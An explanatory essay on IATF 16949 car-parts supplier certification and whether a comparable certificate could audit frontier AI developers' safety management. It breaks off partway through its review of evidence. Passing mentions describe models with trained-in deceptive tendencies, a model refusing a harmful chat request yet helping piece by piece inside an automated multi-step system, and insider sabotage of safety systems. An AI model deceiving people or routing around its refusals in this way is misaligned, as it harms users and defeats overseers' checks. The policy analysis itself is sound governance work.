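# Certifying an AI developer's safety management system: what automotive supplier certification suggests

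## What the automotive certificate covers and how a site is audited

IATF 16949 is the car industry's shared standard for quality management. The International Automotive Task Force, a group of carmakers and trade associations, wrote the standard and runs the certification scheme. A factory that makes car parts hires an outside company to audit it against the standard. If the factory passes, it receives a certificate that lasts three years, with a further audit each year. More than 100,000 factories hold the certificate.

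This scheme is a reasonable starting point for anyone who wants outside checks on how AI developers manage safety. It has worked across borders for about 25 years, and its auditors assess how a company works, so they do not have to test every product themselves. Whether the practice would carry over to a company whose product is an AI model depends on what the certificate attests, which is less than a casual reader might assume from the word "certified".

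### The system and the part

A *management system* is the set of policies, procedures, roles, records and checks an organisation uses to control its work. In a factory that makes brake calipers, it includes the work instructions at each station, the schedule for recalibrating gauges, the rule about who may stop the line, and the file of customer complaints. *Certification* is a third party's written statement, after an audit, that a management system meets a standard. The third party is a *certification body*, a company such as TÜV NORD in Germany or BSI in Britain. It audits the site, issues the certificate, and can suspend or withdraw it.

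*Part approval* is a separate step. Before a supplier delivers a new part, the carmaker buying it must accept that particular part and the process that makes it. Industry documents call the carmaker the OEM (original equipment manufacturer). The usual approval procedure is the production part approval process (PPAP).

The certificate covers a site's system, while the carmaker approves each part separately. Even a plant with a spotless audit record needs the carmaker's approval for a new caliper. Ford publishes one set of supplier requirements for IATF 16949 and another for part approval (PPAP). According to IATF's *Latest News*, Ford revised both in June 2026 and added an appendix on software to the part-approval set.

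IATF 16949 inherits a limit from ISO 9001, the general quality standard it builds on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 9001, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) brings together the bodies that vet certifiers. Their *IAF ISO Communique Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* states that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, not its products. A certificate should give a buyer confidence that the company can consistently produce conforming products, but it does not guarantee that every item conforms or certify the product against any standard.

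### From many schemes to one

When ISO published its first quality standards in the 1980s, most carmakers already had their own schemes for suppliers. *Trends in Teaching Supplier Quality Assurance in the Global Automotive Industry* lists the American ones as Chrysler's Supplier Quality Assurance Manual, Ford's Q-101 standard and General Motors' Targets for Excellence. Suppliers in Europe faced EAQF in France, VDA 6.1 in Germany and AVSQ in Italy. A company with customers in Detroit, Stuttgart and Turin could have to answer several sets of questions about the same factory.

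The Americans moved first. In late 1992, purchasing and quality executives from the three Detroit carmakers agreed to replace their separate standards with a single one, according to *The QS-9000 Standard is Obsolete*, by the certification body SRI. That standard, QS-9000, appeared in August 1994. It was based on ISO 9001, with added requirements that all three companies shared and a final part for each company's own requirements.

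In 1999 the IATF, working with ISO's technical committee for quality management, produced ISO/TS 16949, which combined the American and European schemes. Quality Digest wrote in 2002 that a supplier with customers in several countries could satisfy QS-9000 and the French, German and Italian schemes through one audit, if it also met each customer's own extra requirements. The last QS-9000 certificates expired in December 2006. In October 2016 the IATF replaced ISO/TS 16949 with a standard under its own name, IATF 16949:2016, which is still in force.

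According to ISO's *A new evolution for quality management in the automotive industry* (2016), suppliers apply IATF 16949 as a supplement to ISO 9001:2015, whose structure and requirements it keeps. A car-parts plant works under three layers of rules. ISO 9001 is general enough for a hospital or a steelworks, IATF 16949 adds what the car industry as a whole wants, and each carmaker adds customer-specific requirements for its own suppliers. Brown (2025), in *The IATF 16949 Rules 6th Edition’s Impact on Certification Compliance Auditing*, stresses that a supplier has to find and build in every customer-specific requirement that applies to it, and that auditors check whether it has. Brown heads BSI's automotive business and spent twelve years managing oversight for the IATF.

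Because of that third layer, the old schemes never fully merged. General Motors alone revised its requirements three times in 2025, according to the IATF news page. Suppliers have complained, and the IATF has made the matter one of five priorities for the standard's second edition, which it plans to publish in mid-2027. According to IATF France's *New IATF Stakeholder Communiqué* (2026), the drafters hope to move requirements that several carmakers share into the standard itself. They also want simpler wording, better control of suppliers further down the chain, closer attention to the launch of new products, and stronger quality management for software embedded in parts. Certified plants will have to adapt by the end of the changeover to the next ISO 9001. Ireland's standards authority expected the new ISO 9001 in October 2026 (NSAI, *ISO 9001 Revision information*, 2025).

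Most of the organisations that write IATF 16949 are carmakers, the customers of the suppliers certified to it. IATF France's *IATF Global* names eleven carmakers as members: BMW, Ford, Geely, General Motors, IVECO, Jaguar Land Rover, Mercedes-Benz, Renault, Stellantis, Volkswagen and Volvo Group. The industry associations of the United States, Italy, France, Britain and Germany are also members. VDA QMC's *IATF Stakeholder Communiqués* records that two more Chinese manufacturers, BYD and Chery, joined in the first half of 2026. No Japanese or Korean carmaker is on the list. Membership gives the standard commercial force, because a member can make certification a condition of doing business. IVECO, the truck maker, already required it of its suppliers when it joined. For most of its history the IATF had no legal form. In March 2026 it announced that it had become a non-profit association with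 its seat in Brussels, and IATF (2026) assured certified companies that their audits would not change.

### Which sites can hold a certificate

Only a production site, not a whole company, can hold an IATF 16949 certificate, and the site must make parts to a customer's specification for the automotive industry. According to VDA QMC's *FAQs on the IATF Certification Scheme*, from the German car industry's quality centre, parts count if the vehicle's maker or owner installs them permanently or connects them electronically. The IATF has added a few parts that meet neither condition, such as jacks, floor mats and owner's manuals.

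Much of what determines a part's quality happens away from the factory floor, in design offices, purchasing departments and laboratories. If an office in another city designs the part or buys the steel, the auditors treat it as a "remote support location" and audit it as part of the plant's system, but it gets no certificate of its own. *A Deep Dive Into Eligibility Criteria in IATF Rule 6th Edition*, by the American certification body NSF, gives the example of an office in the United States that supports two plants in Korea, one in Mexico and one in Germany. Since 2025, only one certification body audits such an office, and it must pass its reports to the other certification bodies involved.

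A second building can share the main plant's certificate only if it belongs to the same legal entity, exists only to support the main plant or receive support from it, runs under the same management system, and lies within ten miles and an hour's drive. Larger groups can use a "corporate scheme", in which a central location defines a common system for at least two plants and auditors spend somewhat less time at each. The reduction used to reach 40 percent of audit days for the biggest groups, and Brown reports that the IATF has cut it to 15 percent for everyone. Evidently the carmakers were not convinced that having a common system on paper meant each plant needed much less auditing.

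### The three-year cycle

The standard sets out what the supplier must do, and a companion document, the IATF Rules, sets out how certification bodies must plan audits, how long they must spend on site and what they must do with their findings. The sixth edition of the Rules took effect on 1 January 2025, and Plexus International's *IATF Rules 6th edition* (2024) outlines it section by section.

A plant seeking its first certificate starts with a two-part readiness review. Auditors first check that the plant is eligible and that its documented system includes everything the standard requires. They then go to the shop floor to see whether people work the way the documents describe. TÜV NORD's *Description of the Certification Procedure IATF 16949:2016* (2026) uses the Japanese manufacturing term *gemba*, meaning the place where the work happens, for this second step. The review takes at least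 a day and a half, according to NSF's *IATF Rule 6th Edition*, and auditors must spend at least 30 percent of that time on the manufacturing process.

If the review goes well, the certification audit follows and checks the whole management system against every applicable requirement. Two surveillance audits follow, at roughly twelve and twenty-four months. Each may cover only part of the system, but together they have to cover all of it. Before three years are up, a renewal audit covers the entire system again and the cycle restarts. Until 2025 a site could instead choose surveillance audits every six or nine months, but now only yearly audits are allowed. The certification body cancels the certificate of a site that misses its audit window.

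At least thirty days before the audit, the plant sends the auditors its internal audit results, its management's review of the system, its performance against targets since the last visit, and its customers' complaints and scorecards. TÜV NORD also requires all shifts and all automotive manufacturing processes to be running during the audit, and will postpone it if they are not. On site, the auditors follow a process from start to finish and compare its results with its targets, which is more demanding than confirming that a procedure exists. If a plant is missing a member carmaker's targets for quality or delivery, the audit is four to eight hours longer, according to Brown, so that the auditors can find out why. This is one point where an audit of the system includes evidence about the parts themselves, though only indirectly, through the customer's figures.

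### Nonconformities and their deadlines

A *nonconformity* is a recorded failure to meet a requirement of the standard, which the auditor grades as major or minor. Roughly, a major nonconformity means that a required part of the system is missing or has broken down, or that defective parts will probably reach a customer. A minor one is a lapse that leaves the system working overall. The most common major nonconformities worldwide in 2024 concerned how plants respond to problems, with problem solving first, followed by the handling of nonconformities and corrective action.

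For a major nonconformity the clock starts at the closing meeting, when the auditors present their findings. Within 15 days the plant must send evidence of four things:

- containment, meaning what it has done to keep suspect parts away from customers, and whether that has worked;
- correction of the immediate fault;
- an analysis of the root cause, including the method used and whether the same cause could affect other processes or products;
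- a plan for "systemic corrective action", a change to the management system that removes the cause, along with a way of verifying that the change works.

Within 60 days the plant must show that it has carried out the plan and supply the verification results. For a minor nonconformity, the plant has 60 days to send everything, with no earlier deadline.

This order makes sense for the customer because suspect parts could ship tomorrow, while fixing the system may take weeks. The 2025 Rules cut the time allowed for the first step from 20 days to 15. The certification body used to have 90 days to decide whether all of the plant's evidence was acceptable. It must now settle the 15-day response, including any resubmission, within 30 days of the closing meeting, and NSF warns that a missed deadline means withdrawal of the certificate. Brown reads these changes as a response to an old industry complaint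 that certification bodies closed findings late and inconsistently.

If a plant has a major nonconformity, an auditor has to return by day 90 to check that the corrective action is effective. Documents alone are not enough, and the plant gets one attempt. A reviewer at the certification body then makes the final decision by day 120. Reported nonconformities also start the process that can lead to the certificate being suspended or withdrawn.

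### One plant from 2025 to 2028

An imaginary caliper plant illustrates how the audit intervals fit together. Its certification audit ends on Friday 14 March 2025, and every later audit date is counted from that day.

| Date | Event | Permitted timing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Readiness review: documents first, then the shop floor | Before the certification audit |
| 14 March 2025 | Last day of the certification audit; auditors record two minor nonconformities | Starts the clock |
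| 13 May 2025 | Deadline for the plant's evidence on both | 60 days |
| 2 June 2025 | Certification body issues a certificate valid to 1 June 2028 | Three years |
| 12 March 2026 | Last day of the first surveillance audit; auditors record one major nonconformity | 14 December 2025 to 14 June 2026 |
| 11 March 2027 | Last day of the second surveillance audit | 14 December 2026 to 14 June 2027 |
| 21 January 2028 | Last day of the renewal audit | 14 December 2027 to 14 March 2028 |
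| 1 June 2028 | First certificate expires | Three years |

Suppose the major nonconformity in March 2026 concerns torque wrenches. An auditor on the assembly line notices that three have no calibration stickers. The wrenches are also missing from the plant's calibration list, and nobody can say how tightly they have been fastening bolts since the autumn.

By 27 March the plant has to show that it has quarantined and checked the calipers in stock, told the carmaker about those already shipped, and calibrated the wrenches. It also has to explain why this happened, and "the technician forgot" is not an acceptable root cause. Suppose the plant finds that its purchasing procedure requires new measuring equipment to go to the calibration laboratory but does not cover hand tools, and that two other lines have the same gap. It plans to change the procedure and to check every tool purchase against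 the calibration list for a month.

If the certification body rejects this first response, it and the plant have until 11 April to resolve the problem. By 11 May the plant sends proof that the new procedure is in use, with the results of the month's checks. The auditor returns by 10 June, picks some recently bought tools and looks for them on the list. The certification body decides by 10 July. The plant keeps making and shipping calipers throughout these four months.

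A site can meet the deadline for its renewal audit and still not have time to close a major nonconformity before its certificate expires. The renewal audit must finish within three years of the last day of the certification audit, and the certificate runs for three years from its own start date. (The dates in the table follow the pattern of a real entry in the BSI directory, which runs from 4 July 2024 to 3 July 2027.) If the caliper plant finished its renewal audit on the last permitted day, 14 March 2028, it would have 79 days before its certificate expired, but a major nonconformity can take 120 days to close. Finishing on 21 January gives the plant the full 120 days, until 20 May, and leaves twelve more before the certificate expires.

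The plant may well win orders for several new calipers during these three years. It submits each one for part approval on the carmaker's timetable, and a new caliper does not by itself change any of the dates in the table. At each visit, the auditors check whether the plant has a working process for making calipers to the specification and catching those that don't meet it, not whether a particular caliper will stop a car.

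### How many sites hold a certificate

In March 2026, IATF reported nearly 105,000 certified organisations in more than 100 countries. VDA QMC's *IATF* has since reported more than 106,000 certificates, 41 certification bodies and over 3,800 auditors, or about one auditor for every 28 certificates. The totals include suspended certificates, which remain valid under the Rules.

The number of certified sites has grown steadily. NSF's *IATF Transition and Industry Status Update* reported 68,355 at the end of January 2018, when plants were still moving over from the old standard. VDA QMC's *IATF 16949 certificates globally* reported 93,713 at the end of 2023, and the total passed 100,000 within the next two years.

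Most of these plants are in China. VDA QMC's *Statistics and data on the IATF* gives 63,293 Chinese certificates in April 2026, about 60 percent of the world total. India came second with 7,820 and South Korea third with 5,349; the United States had 3,699 and Germany 2,681. The scheme grew out of an agreement among three companies in Detroit, and no Chinese carmaker had a seat in the IATF until Geely joined in 2021. Tens of thousands of firms, under very different governments, have evidently accepted the same audit. The certificate counts do not measure how much the audit has improved their parts.

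### Terms from AI

The behaviour of a modern AI model comes from its *weights*, a very large set of numbers that its developer produces by training rather than by hand. A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

A *training run* is one execution of the process that sets or changes a model's weights. In the first and longest run, the model usually learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Later runs, which include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, adjust those weights. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring method grades the attempts, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

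An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might measure whether a model can find and exploit security holes in software, or how often it reports a task as finished when it is not. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests for, what thresholds trigger action, and what action it takes. For example, a developer might commit not to release a model without stronger safeguards if evaluations show that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

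In car industry terms, a safety framework belongs to the developer's management system, along with the staff, records and internal checks that put it into practice. An evaluation result is closer to the evidence for part approval, because it concerns one model with one set of weights.

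## The argument for certifying the developer

Many proposals for regulating advanced AI resemble part approval. They apply to certain models and require whoever trains one to test it or explain how they will keep it safe. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue instead for *entity-based regulation*, in which the law applies to a developer because of facts about the company, such as how much it spends on research, and the rules cover its activities as a whole.

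### Why thresholds for models go out of date

Laws that cover only some AI models usually select them by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. No research had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold, and most of the bill's supporters defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

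In the same month, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The longer o1 could reason, the better it did on many tasks, but a count of training operations doesn't include the computation used for that reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Other frontier developers soon began training models to reason this way too.

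The operations are also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether operations count twice when a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, whether to include the computing power used to generate artificial training text, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Each question has several defensible answers, and once legislators chose one, developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are nowhere near the frontier.

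A law could instead specify a dangerous behaviour, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about how to measure such tendencies, and that a developer would have good reason not to look for them if finding one made it subject to the law.

Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold will also need adjusting, but generalist legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) are more accepting of thresholds in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested in the month of the veto. They consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to make sure they can replace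 the measure itself as well as the number. If lawmakers can do that quickly, the ageing of compute thresholds is inconvenient but doesn't justify abandoning rules about models.

### Risks that a test of one model would miss

The other half of the case, which does not depend on thresholds, is that even a perfect test of the released model would miss some of the developer's failures. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

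Models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable model that has no access to dangerous biological data and a much weaker one that has access. Each model might pass a test on its own.

Some supporters of certifying the developer compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A drug already in the pharmacy does not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so American law approves drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of banking law applies to the bank. They put AI with the banks because a widely used model needs constant monitoring against new attacks. A brake caliper is more like the drug, since its maker can no longer change it once it is on a car. Carmakers certify suppliers because they want the next hundred thousand calipers to match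 the one they approved. The banking argument is therefore a good reason to watch AI developers closely, but it does not explain why the automotive certificate exists.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier AI Auditing* by asking what an auditor could get wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's more than forty contributors, so the two works are not independent support for the idea. The paper describes four ways an audit can make what it calls an *abstraction error*, which means being right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company.

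- The auditor examines the well-behaved public model while something riskier sits elsewhere. Developers also keep research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- The model stays the same but its surroundings change. Giving it a new tool or loosening a filter can be enough to make last month's findings misleading.
- Components that are safe separately turn out to be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window and still help with it, piece by piece, as part of an automated system that carries out many steps. The reverse also happens, when strong controls keep a worrying model fairly safe.
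- The public service is secure and the company behind it is not. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

Their organisation-level principle, that auditors should judge a company's safety and security practices as a whole, follows from this. They would have lead auditors examine models and the software around them, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who decides what and whether staff feel free to object. Hardware is relevant because a large training run uses a great many chips even if nobody has announced it. A developer that cannot account for its computing power either does not fully understand what it is doing or does not want the auditor to understand it.

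The argument for certifying developers is compatible with testing models. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe includes the auditor's own tests of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep rules about models and uses but give them a smaller role.

### Rules that make a company plan

Entity-based regulation settles whom the law covers. What the law should then require is a separate matter, and here the automotive scheme has a close relative in government. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe rules that require a company to work out its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow it. They contrast these with the two more familiar kinds of rule, which fix either the technology a company uses or the result it achieves. (*Regulatory Markets* (2023) gives some other names for management-based regulation, including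 "risk-based" and "enforced self-regulation".)

| Kind of rule | What the regulator sets | Example for a meat plant | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Equipment or steps | Chill the meat with a specified machine | Put a specified filter on the model's answers |
| Performance-based | The result | Keep *Salmonella* below a set level | Keep the model's score on a test of weapons knowledge below a set level |
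| Management-based | Planning and control | Find where contamination could get in, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records | Identify how the model could cause serious harm, set thresholds, test against them and keep records |

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a technology rule works when companies are similar and their methods change slowly, because one good method will then suit them all. A performance rule works when the regulator can easily measure results. Management-based rules are most useful when the regulator can neither prescribe a method nor easily measure results, but the companies know their own operations well enough to find the hazards.

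Food safety is the main example. In the 1990s American regulators began to require meat, poultry and fish processors to identify the points in their process where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it, and correct the process when the limit was exceeded. The regulators did not specify the limits. After the change, the share of meat samples with *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, although those figures do not rule out other causes.

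Compliance was poor at first. When the US Department of Agriculture looked closely at 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards. The department had inspectors in every plant. They could see whether workers followed the plan but did not have the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Fish processors got one visit a year, covering one product line, and about half the time that line was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork. (TÜV NORD would postpone an automotive audit in that situation.)

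In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese, a law professor who also co-wrote the 2003 paper, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, apply the idea to AI. They argue that AI systems differ too much from one another, and change too fast, for fixed design rules or a single performance test. A general-purpose model can do so many things that a regulator could not list all the outputs to worry about, let alone monitor them. They make an exception for AI with a narrow job, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which they think should pass the same test as any other brakes. They would also allow specific rules where the right behaviour is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm. For everything else, they want developers to run a risk management system, with outside audits to stop them from going "through the motions".

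They cite studies from other fields in which management-based rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. Coglianese is more guarded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, where he and Nash conclude that such methods deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

A carmaker can check a brake caliper's dimensions, test its metal and run the brake repeatedly until something breaks, so it has good evidence about the part as well as the plant that makes it. The case for management-based rules in AI starts from the claim that the product is hard to measure. If so, regulators need the system audit more than carmakers do, but they have less to check it against. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the conditions that stop a regulator from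 setting technical standards also make it hard to tell what good management looks like.

### Testing every model, or regulating uses

People who would rather test every model before release reply that the weights cause the harm. A company with excellent procedures and an honest staff can train a safe model in March and a dangerous one in June, and no one will be able to tell which is which from an audit of the company in January. American regulators do not let a drug company skip the approval of a new drug because its last ten were fine. Brundage and colleagues recount that approval before sale became mandatory only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also report that government institutes in Britain and the United States, testing models before release, found problems that the developers then fixed. Such tests do not have to be perfect to be worth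 requiring. The burden also falls on a handful of developers, not on everyone who merely uses AI.

A developer may use a model inside the company for months before release, or never release it, so a test required only before release can come too late or not at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous tendencies are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. An advocate of testing can answer that the law should also require tests before internal use. That would close some of the gap but make it harder to say exactly when a test is due.

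Supporters of regulating uses point out that the same model can suggest recipes and screen loan applicants. Only the loan screening needs much supervision, and banking regulators already know what fair lending involves. On this view, harm depends mostly on where and how people use a model, so the law should set requirements for hospitals, lenders and carmakers that use AI, and let developers experiment without licences. Such rules also apply regardless of who trained the model, whereas an entity-based law with a $1 billion threshold would miss a smaller company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this point and say they have no very good answer.

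They have two complaints about rules on uses. The first is that users cannot find or fix a tendency to deceive that training has put into a model, and may be deceived themselves. The second is that such rules are costly to follow. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems affected people's access to jobs or services. By their reading, a firm might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. That is a fair criticism of a loosely worded bill, but a narrower bill could avoid the problem.

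These views conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest. Carmakers certify the plant and approve the part, and the law still regulates how people drive. The main disagreement is about which check to rely on most, and that depends largely on how well anyone can test a model. If evaluations reliably found dangerous behaviour in a model, there would be much less reason to study the company that trained it.

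### From entity-based regulation to a certificate

Someone could accept everything Ball and Ramakrishnan say and still not want certification, because they leave open what a covered developer should have to do. At the light end, it might only have to disclose its riskiest activities and its safety test results. It might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions. At the heavy end, they mention how nuclear power plants are regulated, with operating licences and continuous government inspection. An automotive-style certificate would fall somewhere in the middle.

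The automotive comparison does not come from Brundage and colleagues either. Their appendix on lessons from other industries covers food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing (hiring people to break into a company's own computers) and financial auditing, but not car-parts suppliers. Cars appear in the introduction, in a list of things that often get more independent scrutiny than AI. Brundage and colleagues advocate outside audits of developers, at several levels of assurance, but they warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. That warning is hard to reconcile with a three-year certificate and a yearly visit.

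So the case for copying the automotive scheme has to stand on its own. It rests on six premises:

1. **Auditing a system tells us about its products.** Auditing a parts plant is worthwhile if well-run plants make better parts. For AI, developers with better safety management would have to produce safer models.
2. **That link survives a new training run.** The caliper plant may make the same part on the same line for years. A developer can change how its model behaves several times between two yearly audits.
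3. **A certificate makes product-by-product checks unnecessary.** Carmakers do not believe this about their own suppliers, but it is what people tend to have in mind when they hope that certification could spare regulators from testing every model.
4. **A shared standard exists.** The requirements have to be specific enough that two competent auditors who visited the same developer would find roughly the same faults.
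5. **Auditors are able, independent and well informed.** They need to understand how developers train and test models, see the records that matter, and be able to deliver bad news without losing their living.
6. **Failing costs something.** A parts plant that loses its certificate may lose its customers. A developer would need something comparable to fear.

Relying on the certificate alone requires all six premises. A weaker version would audit the developer's system every year and also test each new model, which is much closer to what carmakers do. This version doesn't need premise 3, because the certificate no longer replaces the test. It doesn't need premise 2 either, because when a training run changes a model, a new test provides evidence of how it behaves, and nobody has to rely on the last audit for that.

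The weaker version keeps Premise 1, but the audit no longer has to predict a model's behaviour. It does have to find things that a model test would miss, such as whether the developer hides bad results, protects its weights, or runs riskier models internally. This version still needs a shared standard, good auditors and a real penalty for failure.

Food regulation offers a precedent for the combination. The Department of Agriculture required hazard plans from meat plants and also set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, with a sampling programme to check them. Coglianese and Lazer explain that sampling was not enough by itself, because inspectors could test only a little of the meat and some of it had to ship before the laboratory results came back.

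Adding model tests brings back the problem of deciding what counts as a new model, which entity-based regulation was supposed to avoid. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and build new software around them, and it would be unreasonable to require a full test after every small change. For disclosure, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its models. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model. A testing rule could use the same trigger, although the developer would then be the first to judge whether its decision was big enough to count.

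## Whether certified suppliers make better products

Premise 1, that we can learn about a system's products by auditing the system, could be true for three reasons. Well-run plants may be more likely to apply for a certificate (*selection*). Preparing for audits may make plants better (a *treatment* effect). Or auditors' findings may be good predictors of which plants will later ship defective parts (*prediction*).

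Each claim needs its own kind of study. To detect selection, a researcher checks whether the plants that later certified already made better products than the others. To detect a treatment effect, the researcher compares the change in defects after certification with the change at similar plants that never certified. Ideally, a carmaker would randomly choose which suppliers had to certify this year and which could wait. To test prediction, the researcher needs only audit results and a record of what went wrong afterwards, without an uncertified group.

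A certificate's value also depends on who uses it. A buyer choosing between two unknown suppliers can benefit from selection alone, because if good plants are more likely to be certified, the certificate is a useful signal even if certification never improved a plant. A regulator that requires every supplier to be certified loses that signal. If every frontier developer had to be certified, the case for the audit would rest on treatment and prediction.

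### What the car industry knows about its own certificate

There is little evidence on whether certified suppliers make better car parts. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* (Shah, Ball and Netessine, 2017) describes evidence on the operational causes of recalls as "almost nonexistent". The paper itself examines factors such as how many factory-installed options a plant has to handle, but not certification. No published study appears to compare defects or recalls at plants certified to IATF 16949 with those at similar uncertified plants. Such a study would be hard to do now, because many carmakers buy only from certified suppliers, and uncertified plants mostly serve other customers.

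Much of the existing evidence is opinion. Ostadi, Aghdasi and Baradaran Kazemzadeh (2010), in *The impact of ISO/TS 16949 on automotive industries and created organizational capabilities*, sent a questionnaire to 57 certified Iranian companies and got 36 usable answers, nearly all from firms with 50 employees or fewer. Respondents reported a benefit on 27 of 35 items, including a lower defect rate, but not on profits, orders or the cost of quality. Complete documentation and written responsibilities were among the highest-scoring items. The respondents were the managers in charge of implementing the standard, and Ostadi and colleagues did not check their answers against defect records.

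American suppliers were less enthusiastic about QS-9000, the Detroit carmakers' earlier standard. In a trade survey, WardsAuto's *Is QS-9000 Working?* (1998), 46 percent of supplier respondents said the standard had improved their manufacturing process and product quality. The rest were unsure or had seen no difference. More than a third of the respondents who worked for carmakers knew of certified suppliers that were still missing their quality targets. One supplier made the selection argument, that the good firms had been good already, and added that "the bad suppliers will still find a way to cheat".

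Two studies of suppliers to Johnson Controls, a large American parts maker, used actual delivery and defect figures. Johnson (2002), in *Empirical study of second‐tier automotive suppliers achieving QS‐9000*, collected each supplier's defective parts per million and on-time delivery record. But every supplier in the survey was certified, so the study can't compare certified firms with uncertified ones. *Linking QS‐9000 to quality performance outcomes* (2001), which covers Johnson Controls as well as its suppliers, reports no direct link between certification and all the measures of performance. As companies' defect rates fell, some began to miss delivery deadlines.

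The launch of QS-9000 would have been a good time to find out more. According to WardsAuto's *The Quality Gap*, most of the Detroit carmakers' direct suppliers had to be certified by the end of 1997, and only about half of the 8,000 affected were certified by 2 January. For a while, thousands of certified and uncertified plants were supplying the same customers, who were already counting defects in the parts they received. The plants that met the deadline were probably better organised to begin with, but a researcher with several years of defect figures could have adjusted for some of that difference.

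The scheme's supporters make larger claims. Brown, citing an IATF brochure, says that certified organisations report systematic defect prevention and less variation in their parts, and he calls lower scrap and warranty costs a direct outcome of the standard's focus on both. IAF's *Study into the value of ISO 9001* (2017) reported clear economic benefits from certification in Asia, based on a survey, interviews with purchasers and visits to certified companies. IAF and ISO, which both have a stake in the result, ran that study with the United Nations' industrial development agency. Their results could still be right, but a more independent group should check them.

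### One certifier's figures

Bureau Veritas (2025), a French certification body, reports that about 22.35 percent of its certified automotive sites supply General Motors, Ford or PSA (a French carmaker now part of Stellantis). Of those sites, 10.44 percent (2.33 percent of all its certified automotive sites) had entered the "red supplier process", which is for suppliers that perform badly. Bureau Veritas considers the low overall percentage evidence that its certification works.

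In a group of 10,000 certified sites with the same proportions, about 2,235 would supply the three carmakers, and 233 of those would enter the process. The other 7,765 could not enter it however bad their parts were, so including them makes the result look better without adding information. The useful figure is the share of the three carmakers' supplier sites that enter the process, which is 10.44 percent.

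Judging whether one in ten is a good rate requires a comparison with uncertified plants serving the same customers, which the announcement does not provide. If 20 percent of those plants would have entered the process, the certified plants were better, but a figure of 10 percent would mean the certificate made no visible difference. Even a gap would not prove that certification improved the plants, since the better plants may have been the ones that sought it.

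Bureau Veritas also says that it had one of the lowest proportions of sites entering the process among the certification bodies that the scheme's American oversight office supervises. That could be because its auditors are better or because its clients are. A certifier could also lower its percentage by signing up more plants that don't supply those three carmakers.

### What happens when there is a comparison group

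Researchers have better evidence on ISO 9001, the general standard on which IATF 16949 builds. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the firms that survived, adopters also grew faster in sales and employment.

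The matching makes this stronger evidence than a survey because it removes some of the differences that existed before certification, though only those that were recorded. An ambitious new manager might both seek a certificate and win more customers, which would make certification look like the cause. The outcomes also aren't product defects. A firm may grow after certification because large customers will now buy from it, even if its products haven't improved.

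Firms that no longer hold the certificate offer a hint about causes. Cândido, Coelho and Peixinho compared Portuguese companies that had lost their ISO 9001 certification with similar companies and found no statistically significant difference in economic performance. The certificate may have done little for them, or they may have kept the good habits and stopped paying for audits.

*The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) examines how well plants follow their required processes, which is closer to what an audit is supposed to change. It matches certified American medical device plants with uncertified ones and follows both over time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects these plants whether or not they hold a certificate, so its inspections provide an outside measure of compliance.

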